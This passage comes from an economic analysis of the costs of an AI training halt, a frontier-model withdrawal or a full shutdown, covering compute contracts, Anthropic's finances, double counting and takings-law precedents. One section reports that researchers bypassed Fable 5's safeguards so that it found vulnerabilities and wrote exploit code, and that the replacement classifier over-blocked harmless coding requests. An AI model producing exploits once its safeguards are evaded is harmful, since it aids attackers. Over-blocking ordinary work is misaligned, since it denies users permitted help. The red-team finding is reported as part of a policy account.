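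Anthropic has promised at least $110 billion to Amazon, about $114.5 billion to Google and $44.9 billion to Microsoft over seven to ten years, according to CNA's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026). If a withdrawal order cancelled these contracts, the three suppliers would lose $269 billion of expected revenue, and Anthropic would no longer have to pay that amount. Counting Anthropic's cancelled obligations as a second loss would wrongly double the total to $539 billion. The actual loss would be much smaller than $269 billion, because the suppliers would avoid spending on electricity and equipment they had not yet built, and could rent some of their chips to others.

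Backlogs also differ greatly in how firmly they bind the customer. Anthropic reportedly pays xAI $1.25 billion a month for computing (Augment, *Anthropic's S-1*). The agreement runs through 2029, but Anthropic can end it from 2027 with 90 days' notice (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026, *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement*). At that price, the last three years of the contract would bring xAI $45 billion, but once Anthropic can give notice, xAI can count on only the next 90 days of payments at any time, or about $3.75 billion.

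Most of Anthropic's other promises seem harder to escape. In September Reuters put the company's planned spending at at least $518 billion over a decade, with about 80% non-cancellable or payable regardless of use, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). The total has since risen to $900.9 billion, although it covers a somewhat different set of agreements. In *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, Kahn (2026) contrasts these commitments with those of Anthropic's customers, many of whom can leave at any time. Five customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

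After a shutdown order, Anthropic could therefore lose its income within days but still owe its suppliers for years. EconoTimes reports that $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. According to The Tech Portal's figures, the company had about $239 billion in cash and short-term investments after its flotation, before the banks took up their extra shares. That money would run out in early 2029 if no supplier released the company from its contract, payments after the first year were evenly spread, and it had no other income or costs. If the government cancelled the contracts, the suppliers would bear the loss instead.

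Anthropic had revenue of $4.59 billion in 2025 and an operating loss of $8.06 billion, so revenue covered only 36% of its costs. Investors in effect paid the rest, and some of them were also suppliers. Amazon, for example, has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, which is one of its large cloud customers. The revenue that cloud companies expect from AI developers therefore depends partly on further investment and partly on sales of AI services, and a withdrawal would end both.

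### What users lose

A user's loss has two parts. One is the benefit above the price paid, which economists call consumer surplus, minus whatever surplus the best permitted alternative provides. The other is the one-off cost of switching:

User's first-year loss = surplus before − surplus from the best alternative + switching cost

Suppose a hypothetical firm pays $1 million a year for AI that saves it $1.8 million in staff time and outside fees, which leaves a surplus of $800,000. More than 1,900 of Anthropic's customers paid at least $1 million in the year to September, so spending at this level isn't unusual.

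Suppose governments withdraw frontier models and the firm switches to an older one that costs $700,000 and saves $1.3 million. Its surplus falls to $600,000. It also spends $150,000 on testing the replacement and rewriting instructions and software that relied on the withdrawn model. In a full AI shutdown, the firm has to hire staff or contractors to do the work instead, and it spends $300,000 on recruiting and training them on top of their pay.

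| Invented firm, $ thousand | Before | Training halt | Frontier-model withdrawal | Full AI shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly benefit | 1,800 | 1,800 | 1,300 | 0 |
| Yearly price | 1,000 | 1,000 | 700 | 0 |
| Yearly surplus | 800 | 800 | 600 | 0 |
| One-off switching cost | – | 0 | 150 | 300 |
| **First-year loss** | – | **0** | **350** | **1,100** |

After a shutdown, the firm keeps the $1 million it would have paid in fees each year, so its damages are $800,000 a year rather than the full $1.8 million benefit.

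The estimate of zero loss from a training halt leaves out future improvements. If a new model would have raised the yearly benefit to $2.1 million at the same price, the halt costs the firm $300,000 a year from the date that model would have arrived. Nobody can measure this loss reliably, because it depends on a model that doesn't exist.

Switching costs probably rise the longer a firm uses AI. After a month, the firm can go back to its old methods fairly easily, but after three years it may have dismissed the people who knew those methods, and its newer staff may never have worked without AI.

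### How large is the benefit?

Customers' spending suggests that many of them value AI at more than its price. *Anthropic's S-1*, a post in OnlyCFO's newsletter for finance executives, reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention is 900%, which means existing customers as a group spend nine times as much as they did a year earlier. But this does not show how much more than the price AI is worth to them, and OnlyCFO doubts that most of them have seen a matching improvement in their own revenue or costs. Some may be paying to experiment, or because they fear falling behind competitors.

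Measures of activity can exaggerate the benefit of AI. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise correspondingly. Valuing AI by coding activity would therefore give a gain up to six times as large as counting releases, and counting downloads might show hardly any gain. But downloads don't measure some benefits, such as more reliable software or shorter working days for programmers.

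Evidence on profits is also mixed. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. Yet the share reporting any effect on earnings before interest and tax stayed at 37%, a figure that does not measure how much those companies gained. Profits can also understate AI's benefits. If every firm in an industry uses AI to cut costs, competition may force them all to lower prices, which passes the gain to their customers. After an industry-wide withdrawal, those customers would bear much of the loss through higher prices.

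Economists can also estimate surplus from the way demand responds to price. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, and *e* is the price elasticity at today's price:

Consumer surplus = spending ÷ (2 × *e*)

With the combined run rate of $131 billion, an elasticity of 1 gives a surplus of about $65 billion a year, and an elasticity of 0.5 gives $131 billion. These elasticities are assumptions, and the formula is least reliable for the heaviest users, whose demand might hardly fall even if the price doubled. The invented firm's surplus is 80% of its spending, within the 50% to 100% range that these elasticities imply.

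The formula is based on spending, so it also misses people who pay nothing, whose entire benefit is surplus. OpenAI says its products have more than a billion weekly users. If AI were worth $1 a month more to each of them than they pay, the total would be $12 billion a year, and at $10 a month it would be $120 billion. Free users could therefore lose as much as all paying customers together, although for most of them the loss would be too small to fight over.

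### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the American government briefly forced two frontier models out of service, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

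At 5:21pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a government directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, in or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Suspends Fable 5, Mythos 5 After US Government Order* cites an NBC News report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick issued it. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including American customers.

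The letter did not explain the security concern in detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company later said that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and prompted it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic objected that the finding was too narrow to justify recalling a commercial product, and that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases.

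Customers lost the two newest models but kept every other Claude model, including Opus 4.8, which already answered requests that Fable 5's safeguards blocked. They could also switch to competitors. When Anthropic tested the behaviour in Amazon's report, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. These tests show that substitutes existed for one task, but they don't establish that the substitutes matched Fable 5 at everything. Anthropic did not say in either of its statements how many customers switched to an older Claude model and how many went to a rival.

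On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and public access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to make sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests. The restored service was slightly worse for some users. A new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, warned businesses not to expect a simple return to normal.

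### What the suspension cost Anthropic

Anthropic has not put a figure on the loss in either statement, but its revenue sets a rough limit. Its annual run rate was about $47 billion when Fable 5 came out, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model*. At that rate, it earned about $2.3 billion from all its products in 18 days. If customers would have spent a fifth of that on the two suspended models, and half of that spending went to rivals or disappeared, Anthropic lost about $230 million in revenue. Both fractions are guesses, and the lost profit would have been smaller.

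The suspension did no obvious damage to Anthropic's quarterly results. Before it began, the company projected second-quarter revenue of $10.9 billion and an operating profit of $559 million, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street*. It took in $11.6 billion and made a profit of $974 million, even though the suspension covered most of the last three weeks of the quarter. Anthropic might have earned more with Fable 5 on sale, but customers had used the model for only three days, so the company had little established revenue to lose.

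Growth slowed after the suspension. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) gives revenue of $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second, an increase of almost 150%. In the third quarter, revenue grew by 47%. However, both models were available again for nearly all of that quarter, at least to some customers. thezvi mentions dissatisfaction with several Claude models, strong competition from OpenAI, possible seasonal effects and Fable's data-retention rules as other explanations. Those rules predated the suspension and required customer data to be kept for 30 days to help Anthropic detect misuse.

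Any lasting harm would more likely come from lost trust. Fortune (2026) suggested that foreign customers might move to suppliers in their own countries, though it noted that Europe had no real answer. According to Semafor's *Anthropic’s conflict with Washington complicates its IPO*, the dispute put extra pressure on the planned flotation. Anthropic's prospectus warned that similar government actions could recur and cause "significant reputational harm", according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The flotation went ahead five months later at a higher valuation than in May, so investors evidently did not regard the harm as severe.

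### Why an industry-wide withdrawal would cost more

The suspension is a poor guide to a general withdrawal because customers could switch to another model of similar quality, often on the same day. Customers readily leave a single model if its price rises, so its elasticity of demand might be 4. Under the surplus formula, the value it provides beyond the alternatives would then be an eighth of spending. Demand for AI as a whole is much less sensitive to price. If we assume an elasticity of 0.5, the surplus equals spending.

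The suspension was also too short and too early to cause much reorganisation. Few firms could have rebuilt their work around Fable 5 in three days. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and said it was trying to restore access as soon as possible, so customers had reason to wait. In a withdrawal with no end date, they would have to replace the models permanently, and many firms would compete for the same engineers and temporary staff at once.

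Customers had no notice of the suspension, which made it harsher in that respect than a planned withdrawal would be. With a few months' warning, they could test older models before losing the new ones and avoid some of the switching cost. In an emergency, governments might not be able to give that much warning.

### What older models would save

The revenue lost in a frontier-model withdrawal depends mainly on whether customers accept older models. OnlyCFO quotes Anthropic's disclosure that models released in the six months to September accounted for over 80% of its third-quarter revenue. An order covering all of those models would put most of the company's revenue at risk, but some would remain, because many customers would presumably take older models if no supplier could offer anything better.

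The following estimates apply that 80% to OpenAI as well and assume that between half and three quarters of the affected spending moves to older models. For paying users, they use the surplus range of $65–130 billion and scale up the invented firm's results. Users therefore lose a quarter of their surplus in a frontier-model withdrawal and face switching costs equal to 15% of their previous spending. In a full shutdown, they lose all of their surplus and face switching costs of 30%.

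| Scope | OpenAI and Anthropic revenue lost, $ billion a year | Paying users' surplus lost, $ billion a year | One-off switching cost, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training halt | little at first | little at first | little |
| Frontier-model withdrawal | 25–50 | 15–35 | 20 |
| Full AI shutdown | 130 | 65–130 | 40 |

The table covers only customers of these two companies and leaves out growth. If spending on AI would have doubled within a year, the annual losses from a permanent shutdown would roughly double. The user figures are much less reliable than the revenue figures.

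If training were halted, no rival could launch a better model, so developers might keep most of their revenue for some time. Developers with similar models would still compete on price, which would reduce their profits but benefit users.

Governments could reduce users' losses at low cost by making sure that older models remain in service. During the June suspension, Opus 4.8 was already running and customers knew how to use it. If Anthropic had retired it when Fable 5 came out, customers would have had to switch to a competitor or wait. Before a withdrawal, a government could require developers to keep at least one permitted model ready to take over, with enough chips to run it. The chips that had run the withdrawn models could run the replacement, so the main constraint would probably be how fast customers could test and adapt their software.

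## Adding the losses without counting them twice

The losses on sites, chips, company values and revenue overlap so heavily that adding them would give a total far larger than investors could lose.

### Count the assets or the claims

A company's shares and debt are claims on what it owns and what it will earn. If a data centre burns down, its owner's shares fall because the building is gone, so the building and the fall in the shares are the same loss. A government can therefore measure the whole loss from a withdrawal by counting either the assets it destroys, including expected profits, or the fall in value of the claims on those assets.

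Suppose a full AI shutdown makes three invented companies worthless. A laboratory has shares worth $50 billion. It rents chips from a cloud company and has promised $40 billion in rent. The cloud company will spend $10 billion of that on electricity and staff, so the chips are worth $30 billion. The cloud company's shares are worth $45 billion because it also owns 30% of the laboratory. A chip maker's shares are worth $20 billion, partly because the cloud company has ordered $15 billion of new chips. None of the three has any debt.

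| Invented companies, $ billion | Naive sum | Assets only | Claims only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory's business or shares | 50 | 50 | 35 (outside shareholders) |
| Cloud company's chips | 30 | 30 | – |
| Cloud company's shares | 45 | – | 45 |
| Rent promised by the laboratory | 40 | – | – |
| Chip maker's business or shares | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Order for new chips | 15 | – | – |
| **Total** | **200** | **100** | **100** |

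Simply adding the losses gives twice the real total. That sum includes both the rent and the value of the chips, which are valuable only because the laboratory will pay that rent. It includes the chip order, although the cloud company would no longer have to pay for it and the chip maker's share price already reflects the profit. It counts the existing chips both as property and in the cloud company's share price, and it counts the $15 billion stake in the laboratory in two companies' shares.

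Borrowing wouldn't change the answer. If the cloud company had borrowed $20 billion against its chips, its shares would be worth $25 billion and its lenders would have a claim for the other $20 billion. It also doesn't matter whether the government pays the company or its investors, as long as it pays only one of them, because paying the company $30 billion for its chips makes it worth $30 billion more to its shareholders.

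### Where real figures overlap

Data-centre owners' spending includes most of the chip makers' sales. The hardware bill therefore counts each chip once, at its owner's book value. It adds only the stock that chip designers still hold and the goods that suppliers have begun to make. The $700 billion estimate for the world's AI equipment is scaled to chip designers' sales, so it already includes chips that server makers are assembling into racks.

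Lost revenue should not be added to any of the three bills, because share prices already reflect it. The revenue figures also overlap. Customers of cloud companies provided 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026). The cloud company bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes on the rest. Anthropic records these fees as a cost, and they rose by $2.7 billion from a year earlier. Adding the cloud companies' fee income to Anthropic's revenue would count the same customer payments twice.

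Contracts between AI companies are much larger. OpenAI agreed in February to add $100 billion over eight years to its $38 billion deal with AWS, according to AP's *OpenAI gets $110 billion in funding from a trio of tech powerhouses* (2026). Including Anthropic's $110 billion, Amazon expects about $248 billion from the two laboratories. OpenAI made up 45% of Microsoft's contract backlog in January, according to the earnings-call transcript in StatementDog's *微軟 (MSFT) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*.

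Whether a laboratory has to honour these contracts after a shutdown changes who loses, but not the total. If Anthropic's $249 billion of cash went to its suppliers instead of its shareholders, the shareholders would lose $249 billion more and the suppliers $249 billion less. The bill stays the same only if the government deducts that cash from what it pays the suppliers.

Debt can also make the same chips appear in several companies' accounts. A special-purpose vehicle bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (capefearadvisors) reports that the vehicle has about $35 billion of debt, that Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of it, and that the details are spread across four other companies' filings. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes how Broadcom notes finance Anthropic's chip rent. Adding up the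 chips, the loans, the guarantee and the rent would count the same hardware up to four times.

### What the technology companies own in the laboratories

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia all own shares in companies that buy their chips or computing. Ramzanali calls this circular equity financing and notes that suppliers have often lent to customers, but that buying customers' shares on this scale appears to be new.

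Amazon has the largest stake in Anthropic. It owned 14.7% after the flotation and could own 23.8%, or about 3.48 billion shares, if it converted all its notes, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. At the closing price on 3 December, those shares would be worth $421 billion, 23 times the roughly $18 billion that Hindustan Times says Amazon has invested.

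Amazon's stake has risen quickly in value. In April, Amazon said the first $8 billion it invested was worth more than $70 billion, according to Fortune (2026). By the end of June, it valued its holding at about $190 billion, according to Globes' *דוחות אמזון מאכזבים; המניה נופלת במסחר המאוחר* (2026). A buyout based on invested capital would therefore pay Amazon a small fraction of what a buyout at market value would.

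Anthropic's $1.95 trillion valuation on 3 December includes shares, options and share awards, but not the roughly $190 billion of new shares that Amazon's notes could convert into. A market-value bill covers debt as well as shares, so the estimates below add that amount and value Anthropic at $2.14 trillion, or about $1.9 trillion after subtracting its cash.

The stakes in OpenAI are harder to value because it has no daily share price. Microsoft held about 27% in March 2026. If that figure predates the new shares issued in the March round, its stake is now about 23%. According to AP, only $15 billion of the $50 billion that Amazon promised in that round was due at first, and the rest depended on conditions. The table raises Amazon's investment and Nvidia's $30 billion by 47% to match the rise in OpenAI's valuation since March.

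| Owner | Stake in Anthropic, $ billion | Stake in OpenAI, $ billion | Share of owner's market value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 421 (232 without converting the notes) | 22–73 | 16–18% |
| Alphabet | 216 | – | 6% |
| Microsoft | at least 1.5 | 285–340 | 8–9% |
| Nvidia | at least 15 | 44 | 2% |

The Anthropic figures, except for Amazon's notes, are the flotation-price values in *Anthropic-Börsengang* adjusted for the rise in the share price up to 3 December. According to that article, the prospectus does not show how many shares Microsoft and Nvidia hold from their 2025 investments, so their totals are minimums. For the last column, Asianet Newsable gives market values of $2.79 trillion for Amazon and $3.49 trillion for Alphabet on 16 November. Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* gives $3.8 trillion for Microsoft and $3.6 trillion for Nvidia a few days later.

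Together the stakes are worth $1.0–1.1 trillion, a little under a third of the two laboratories' combined value. The estimates below count the stakes as part of the laboratories and subtract them from the owners' market values.

A valuer who works from profits has to make a similar correction. Amazon's second-quarter profit included $53.4 billion of non-operating income, mainly from its investment in Anthropic (Sapariya, Ambhore and Savla, 2026, *Amazon postQ*). Treating that gain as profit that Amazon will earn every year would count the Anthropic stake many times over.

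### How the three bills are built

The hardware bill is the sum of the estimated losses on sites and chips. For a full shutdown, it also includes $35–55 billion for chip designers' stock and up to $35 billion for suppliers' unfinished work. The central figure uses the middle of each range. The bill leaves out chip factories and power contracts because most of the losses on them depend on what their owners could sell instead.

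The invested-capital bill starts with the hardware bill, since shareholders and lenders paid for the hardware, and adds the money that investors put into the laboratories and could not get back. The hardware has to be valued after depreciation because laboratories used investors' money to rent chips, and that rent helped the chip owners recover their costs. A government that refunded the laboratories' investors and also paid the original price of the chips would refund some of the same money twice.

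The unrecoverable part is about $10 billion for Anthropic. For OpenAI, the estimate assumes that investors have paid in about $200 billion, including $60 billion before 2026, and that the company has spent $50–150 billion of it. The amount paid in is lower if Amazon has not yet paid the conditional $35 billion. Investors in SpaceX add nothing to the bill, because the hardware figures already include its AI data centres.

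After a training halt, both laboratories would still be worth more than their investors had put in, even if their businesses lost 80% of their value, so the bill includes nothing for those investors. After a frontier-model withdrawal, only OpenAI would be worth less than its investors had put in, by about $140 billion in the worst case.

The market-value bill needs many more assumptions:

| Low / central / high assumption | Value at stake, $ trillion | Training halt | Frontier-model withdrawal | Full AI shutdown |
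|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 3.1 | 20 / 50 / 80% | 70 / 82.5 / 95% | 100% |
| Nvidia, without its laboratory stakes | 3.5 | 20 / 45 / 70% | 45 / 65 / 80% | 70 / 85 / 93% |
| AI businesses of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceX | 1.4 / 2.6 / 3.8 | 10 / 25 / 50% | 30 / 50 / 70% | 100% |
| Other suppliers, landlords and their lenders | – | 0.5 / 1 / 1.5 times Nvidia's loss | same | same |

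The 70% loss for Nvidia in the worst training halt matches the earlier estimate that chip purchases would fall by 71% if owners only replaced worn-out chips. The AI businesses in the third row are counted as 10%, 20% or 30% of the value of Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft without their laboratory stakes, plus 30%, 45% or 60% of the value of SpaceX. These percentages are guesses, because none of the four companies has a separate share price for its AI business. The last row covers companies such as Broadcom, TSMC, the memory makers and Oracle.

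The estimate omits Meta, which earns its money mainly from advertising. Some of Meta's shareholders might welcome a training halt because it would end expensive projects. But in a full shutdown Meta would lose the AI chips that help it choose posts and advertisements, so the total for a full shutdown is probably somewhat too low.

### Three bills for three scopes

All figures are for a permanent withdrawal at the end of 2026. A government would choose one row and pay nothing for the others.

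| Bill and scope, $ billion | Worldwide, low | Worldwide, central | Worldwide, high | United States only, central |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hardware:** training halt | 95 | 230 | 370 | 160 |
| Frontier-model withdrawal | 270 | 500 | 735 | 350 |
| Full AI shutdown | 955 | 1,085 | 1,210 | 760 |
| **Invested capital:** training halt | 95 | 230 | 370 | 160 |
| Frontier-model withdrawal | 270 | 500 | 875 | 350 |
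| Full AI shutdown | 1,015 | 1,195 | 1,370 | 870 |
| **Market value:** training halt | 1,800 | 5,400 | 10,600 | 4,600 |
| Frontier-model withdrawal | 5,000 | 8,500 | 12,700 | 7,400 |
| Full AI shutdown | 8,300 | 11,800 | 15,200 | 10,300 |

The American hardware figures assume that 70% of the world's AI hardware is in the United States. The American market-value figures include all of the losses at OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceX, and assume that half of the other suppliers' losses fall on American companies. Both sets of figures are based on where the hardware or company is, which may differ from where its investors live. For example, foreigners own part of Nvidia, and Americans own part of TSMC.

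The choice between paying for market value and paying for hardware affects the bill more than the choice between a full shutdown and a training halt. The central market-value bill is 11 times the hardware bill in a full shutdown and 23 times in a training halt, which spares most of the hardware. Even the lowest market-value bill for a halt is larger than the highest hardware bill for a full shutdown.

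Returning invested capital costs only slightly more than paying for hardware, because Anthropic still holds most of its investors' money and most of the industry's other spending went into buildings and chips. The difference could grow quickly if the laboratories spent their cash on training and salaries, which have no resale value.

The low and high figures for each bill come from setting every assumption to its lowest or highest value at once. If the errors are mostly independent, the actual loss is likely to be closer to the central figure. But some errors are probably correlated. For example, if customers turned out to value older models highly, chips, buildings and laboratories would all lose less value in a frontier-model withdrawal.

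### Which assumptions move the total most

The next table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others at their central values.

| Bill | Changed assumption | Effect on the worldwide bill, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware, frontier-model withdrawal | Chips lose 25% or 70% of their value instead of 47.5% | −160 or +160 |
| Hardware, full AI shutdown | Chips last three years instead of five | −130 |
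| Hardware, full AI shutdown | Nvidia has 85% of the chip market instead of 75% | −120 |
| Market value, training halt | Nvidia loses 20% or 70% instead of 45%, and other suppliers follow | −1,800 or +1,800 |
| Market value, full AI shutdown | Other suppliers lose half or one and a half times as much as Nvidia, instead of the same | −1,500 or +1,500 |
| Market value, full AI shutdown | AI makes up 10% or 30% of Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft instead of 20% | −900 or +900 |
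| Market value, full AI shutdown | Anthropic's shares are valued at their 25 November low instead of the 3 December close | −840 |

The main uncertainty in the hardware bill for a full shutdown is how much equipment exists and how quickly it ages. Governments could reduce this uncertainty considerably by requiring owners to declare their chips and purchase dates. The split in spending between chips and buildings hardly matters. If buildings took 45% of the money instead of 35%, they would be worth more and the chips less, and the four largest companies' combined loss would change by only a few billion dollars.

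The market-value bill depends mostly on what investors would have earned without the withdrawal. Nobody can observe that, so an inventory of chips would not determine the bill's size. Eight days of movement in Anthropic's share price affect the market-value bill more than the whole hardware cost of a frontier-model withdrawal.

### What a year's delay would add

The hardware bill grows as long as companies buy new equipment faster than their old equipment loses value. If Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spend $1 trillion in 2027, as Fitzgerald expects, and 85% of it is for AI, their AI hardware would be worth $1.47 trillion by the end of that year. This still assumes lives of five years for chips and 20 years for sites.

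| Four companies' AI hardware, $ billion | Chips and servers | Sites | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value at end of 2026 | 504 | 324 | 828 |
| Spending in 2027 | 552 | 298 | 850 |
| Loss of value through ageing | −182 | −25 | −207 |
| **Value at end of 2027** | **874** | **597** | **1,471** |

On the same assumptions, AI hardware bought since the start of 2024 was worth about $345 billion at the end of 2025. The $584 billion of AI spending assumed for 2026 more than doubled that value, even after depreciation.

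In a full shutdown, the central loss for these four companies would rise from about $715 billion at the end of 2026 to $1,270 billion a year later, or about $46 billion for each month of delay. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) quotes Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, telling investors in October that the company was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds, which is roughly 6,200 a day.

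If hardware elsewhere grew at the same rate, the worldwide hardware bill for a full shutdown would rise from $1.1 trillion to $1.9 trillion. Under Lee and Greenbaum's slower forecast, which implies about $890 billion of AI spending by all buyers in 2027, the bill would be about $1.6 trillion.

Spending could also continue well beyond 2027. According to Journal du Net's *OpenAI lève 11 milliards de dollars* (2026), Nvidia has indicated that OpenAI's current and planned commitments amount to about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. At Lee and Greenbaum's prices for chips, buildings and power, 12 gigawatts would cost about $530 billion.

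A government that wasn't ready to order a withdrawal could slow this growth by first stopping new purchases. With no spending in 2027, the four companies' AI hardware would be worth about $685 billion at the end of the year, less than half the amount in the table. Chip makers would lose sales, and scarcity would probably raise the price of existing chips, but the government's future hardware bill would no longer grow by $46 billion a month.

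The market-value bill might not grow in the same way. Amazon expects AWS revenue to rise by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, which would roughly double it and could raise share prices. But investors can lose confidence while construction continues, as they did in the autumn of 2026.

### How a withdrawal differs from a market crash

Ramzanali cites an estimate by the economist Gita Gopinath that an AI bust on the scale of the dot-com crash could erase more than $20 trillion of American household wealth. That is about twice the central estimate of the American market-value bill for a full shutdown, mainly because such a crash would lower the price of nearly all shares, including those of banks and shops that have little to do with AI. The market-value bill covers only losses that the withdrawal causes directly at AI companies and their suppliers.

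Earlier crashes give a sense of scale. According to Ramzanali, the American stock market lost $8.3 trillion in the dot-com crash, and household wealth fell by $17 trillion between 2007 and early 2009. Neither total is adjusted for economic growth since then. The 2007–2009 figure also includes the fall in house prices, so it is a poor benchmark for AI shares.

Hardware would probably keep more of its value in a crash than in a full shutdown. After a crash, owners could still sell their chips, and buyers could use them for any purpose. Some companies would fail, but their customers would get cheaper computing. After a full shutdown, nobody could use AI chips. A crash most closely resembles a training halt, in which demand falls but most uses remain legal.

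The Economist's *What if the AI investment boom faces a chill that shocks markets* points out that railways and fibre-optic cables remained useful long after investors lost their money. AI will leave less behind, because its chips and servers soon become obsolete. In 2025, The Economist thought the financial system could probably absorb an AI bust, since technology companies were paying for most data centres from their profits. The companies have borrowed much more since then.

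The losses could also come faster than they did in the dot-com crash. The Nasdaq took two and a half years to fall 80% after its peak in March 2000, which gave companies time to cut spending and renegotiate contracts. A withdrawal order could stop payments between laboratories, cloud companies and landlords in the same week. Ramzanali warns that even a small problem at one company could spread quickly, because the largest AI, cloud and chip companies own parts of each other.

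In a crash, investors learn that the profits they expected were unlikely, whereas a withdrawal may prevent profits that would otherwise have arrived. If a crash came first, share prices would already have fallen, and the market-value bill would be much smaller. At half the central values, for example, the bill for a full shutdown would fall from $11.8 trillion to $5.9 trillion. The hardware bill would also fall if the government paid the chips' post-crash resale price, but it would hardly change if the government paid their book value.

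## What the law requires a government to pay, and what it would be worth paying

The central estimates for a full AI shutdown in the United States run from $760 billion of lost hardware value to $10.3 trillion of lost market value. A court might order the government to pay for a large part of the loss, or for none of it. The amount would depend heavily on whether officials took the chips or only forbade people to use them.

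Under the Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause, "just compensation" normally means fair market value. When the government only restricts what owners may do, judges decide case by case whether it owes compensation, considering the character of the government's action, its economic impact, and how far it upsets the expectations on which owners reasonably invested. Owners generally must show they have lost all economically viable use of the property, according to Mondaq's *Supreme Court Issues Significant Rulings on Eminent Domain Issues*. The invented data centre kept $82 million of its $100 million value after a training halt and $50 million after a frontier-model withdrawal, so its owner would probably fail that test. After a full shutdown it kept $20 million, all in the building, land and grid connection. The result might then depend on whether judges looked at the chips alone or at the whole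 site.

### A nuclear plant that never opened

The closest precedent is a technology that the American government first encouraged and then judged too dangerous. In 1971 Allied-General Nuclear Services began building a reprocessing plant at Barnwell, South Carolina, to recover uranium and plutonium from spent reactor fuel. Plutonium can also be used in bombs, and while Barnwell was under construction, India carried out its first nuclear test with plutonium from a reprocessing plant. In April 1977 President Carter deferred commercial reprocessing indefinitely. That December the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped considering most of the related licence applications, including Allied-General's. President Reagan lifted the ban in 1981, but Allied-General sued for $500 million rather than ask the commission to start again.

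Allied-General received no compensation. In *Allied-General Nuclear Services v. United States* (1987), the trial judge, Yannello, found the claim premature because the commission had never refused a licence. He added that the company would have lost anyway, since it had built the plant under a law that already let the commission refuse a licence for reasons of defence or public safety. He compared the owners to makers of artificial sweeteners, who profit while a product is legal and bear the loss if new evidence shows that it causes cancer.

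The appeal court agreed in 1988. The Justice Department's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (1988), which urged the Supreme Court not to hear the case, quotes two independent reasons from the judgment. One was that nobody has a right to use property in a way that endangers the public, and the government had stopped the plant to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. The other was that the licensing law had put investors on notice. Officials had urged the company to build, but the judges rejected the argument that the government should therefore pay, because nobody had promised the company an operating licence. The government spent about $100 million on research at the plant between 1977 and 1983 and discussed buying the site, but it had no legal duty to do either.

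If a court accepted public safety as the reason for withdrawing AI, the government could owe nothing under any of the three bills. That is less certain than it was in 1988, because in *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992) the Supreme Court held that a state that removes all the value of a piece of land must pay the owner, unless existing property or nuisance law already ruled out the use. The Court suggested that owners of movable goods should expect less protection, which would weaken chip owners' claims to compensation.

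The licensing reason fits AI poorly, because developers have not needed a federal licence to train or run a model. Under a rule from the Federal Circuit's *Mitchell Arms, Inc. v. United States* (1993), judges have refused claims from companies that voluntarily entered a field already under "pervasive Government control". Nuclear fuel fits that description much better than AI does. A licensing law passed now could therefore reduce what the government might owe for data centres that companies build later, but it would do little about those already built.

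A government's promises to companies can increase the compensation it owes them. Yannello discusses a case in which a statute had assured the chemical company Monsanto that regulators would keep its trade secrets confidential. The Supreme Court held that breaking this assurance could be a taking. A government that wants to be able to withdraw AI cheaply should therefore be careful about what it guarantees to AI investors.

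### Gold mines closed for the war

In October 1942 the War Production Board ordered America's non-essential gold mines to close within 60 days. The board hoped miners and equipment would move to copper and other metals the armed forces needed. Small mines were exempt, and the others stayed shut until the board revoked the order in June 1945. The owners kept their mines and machinery throughout.

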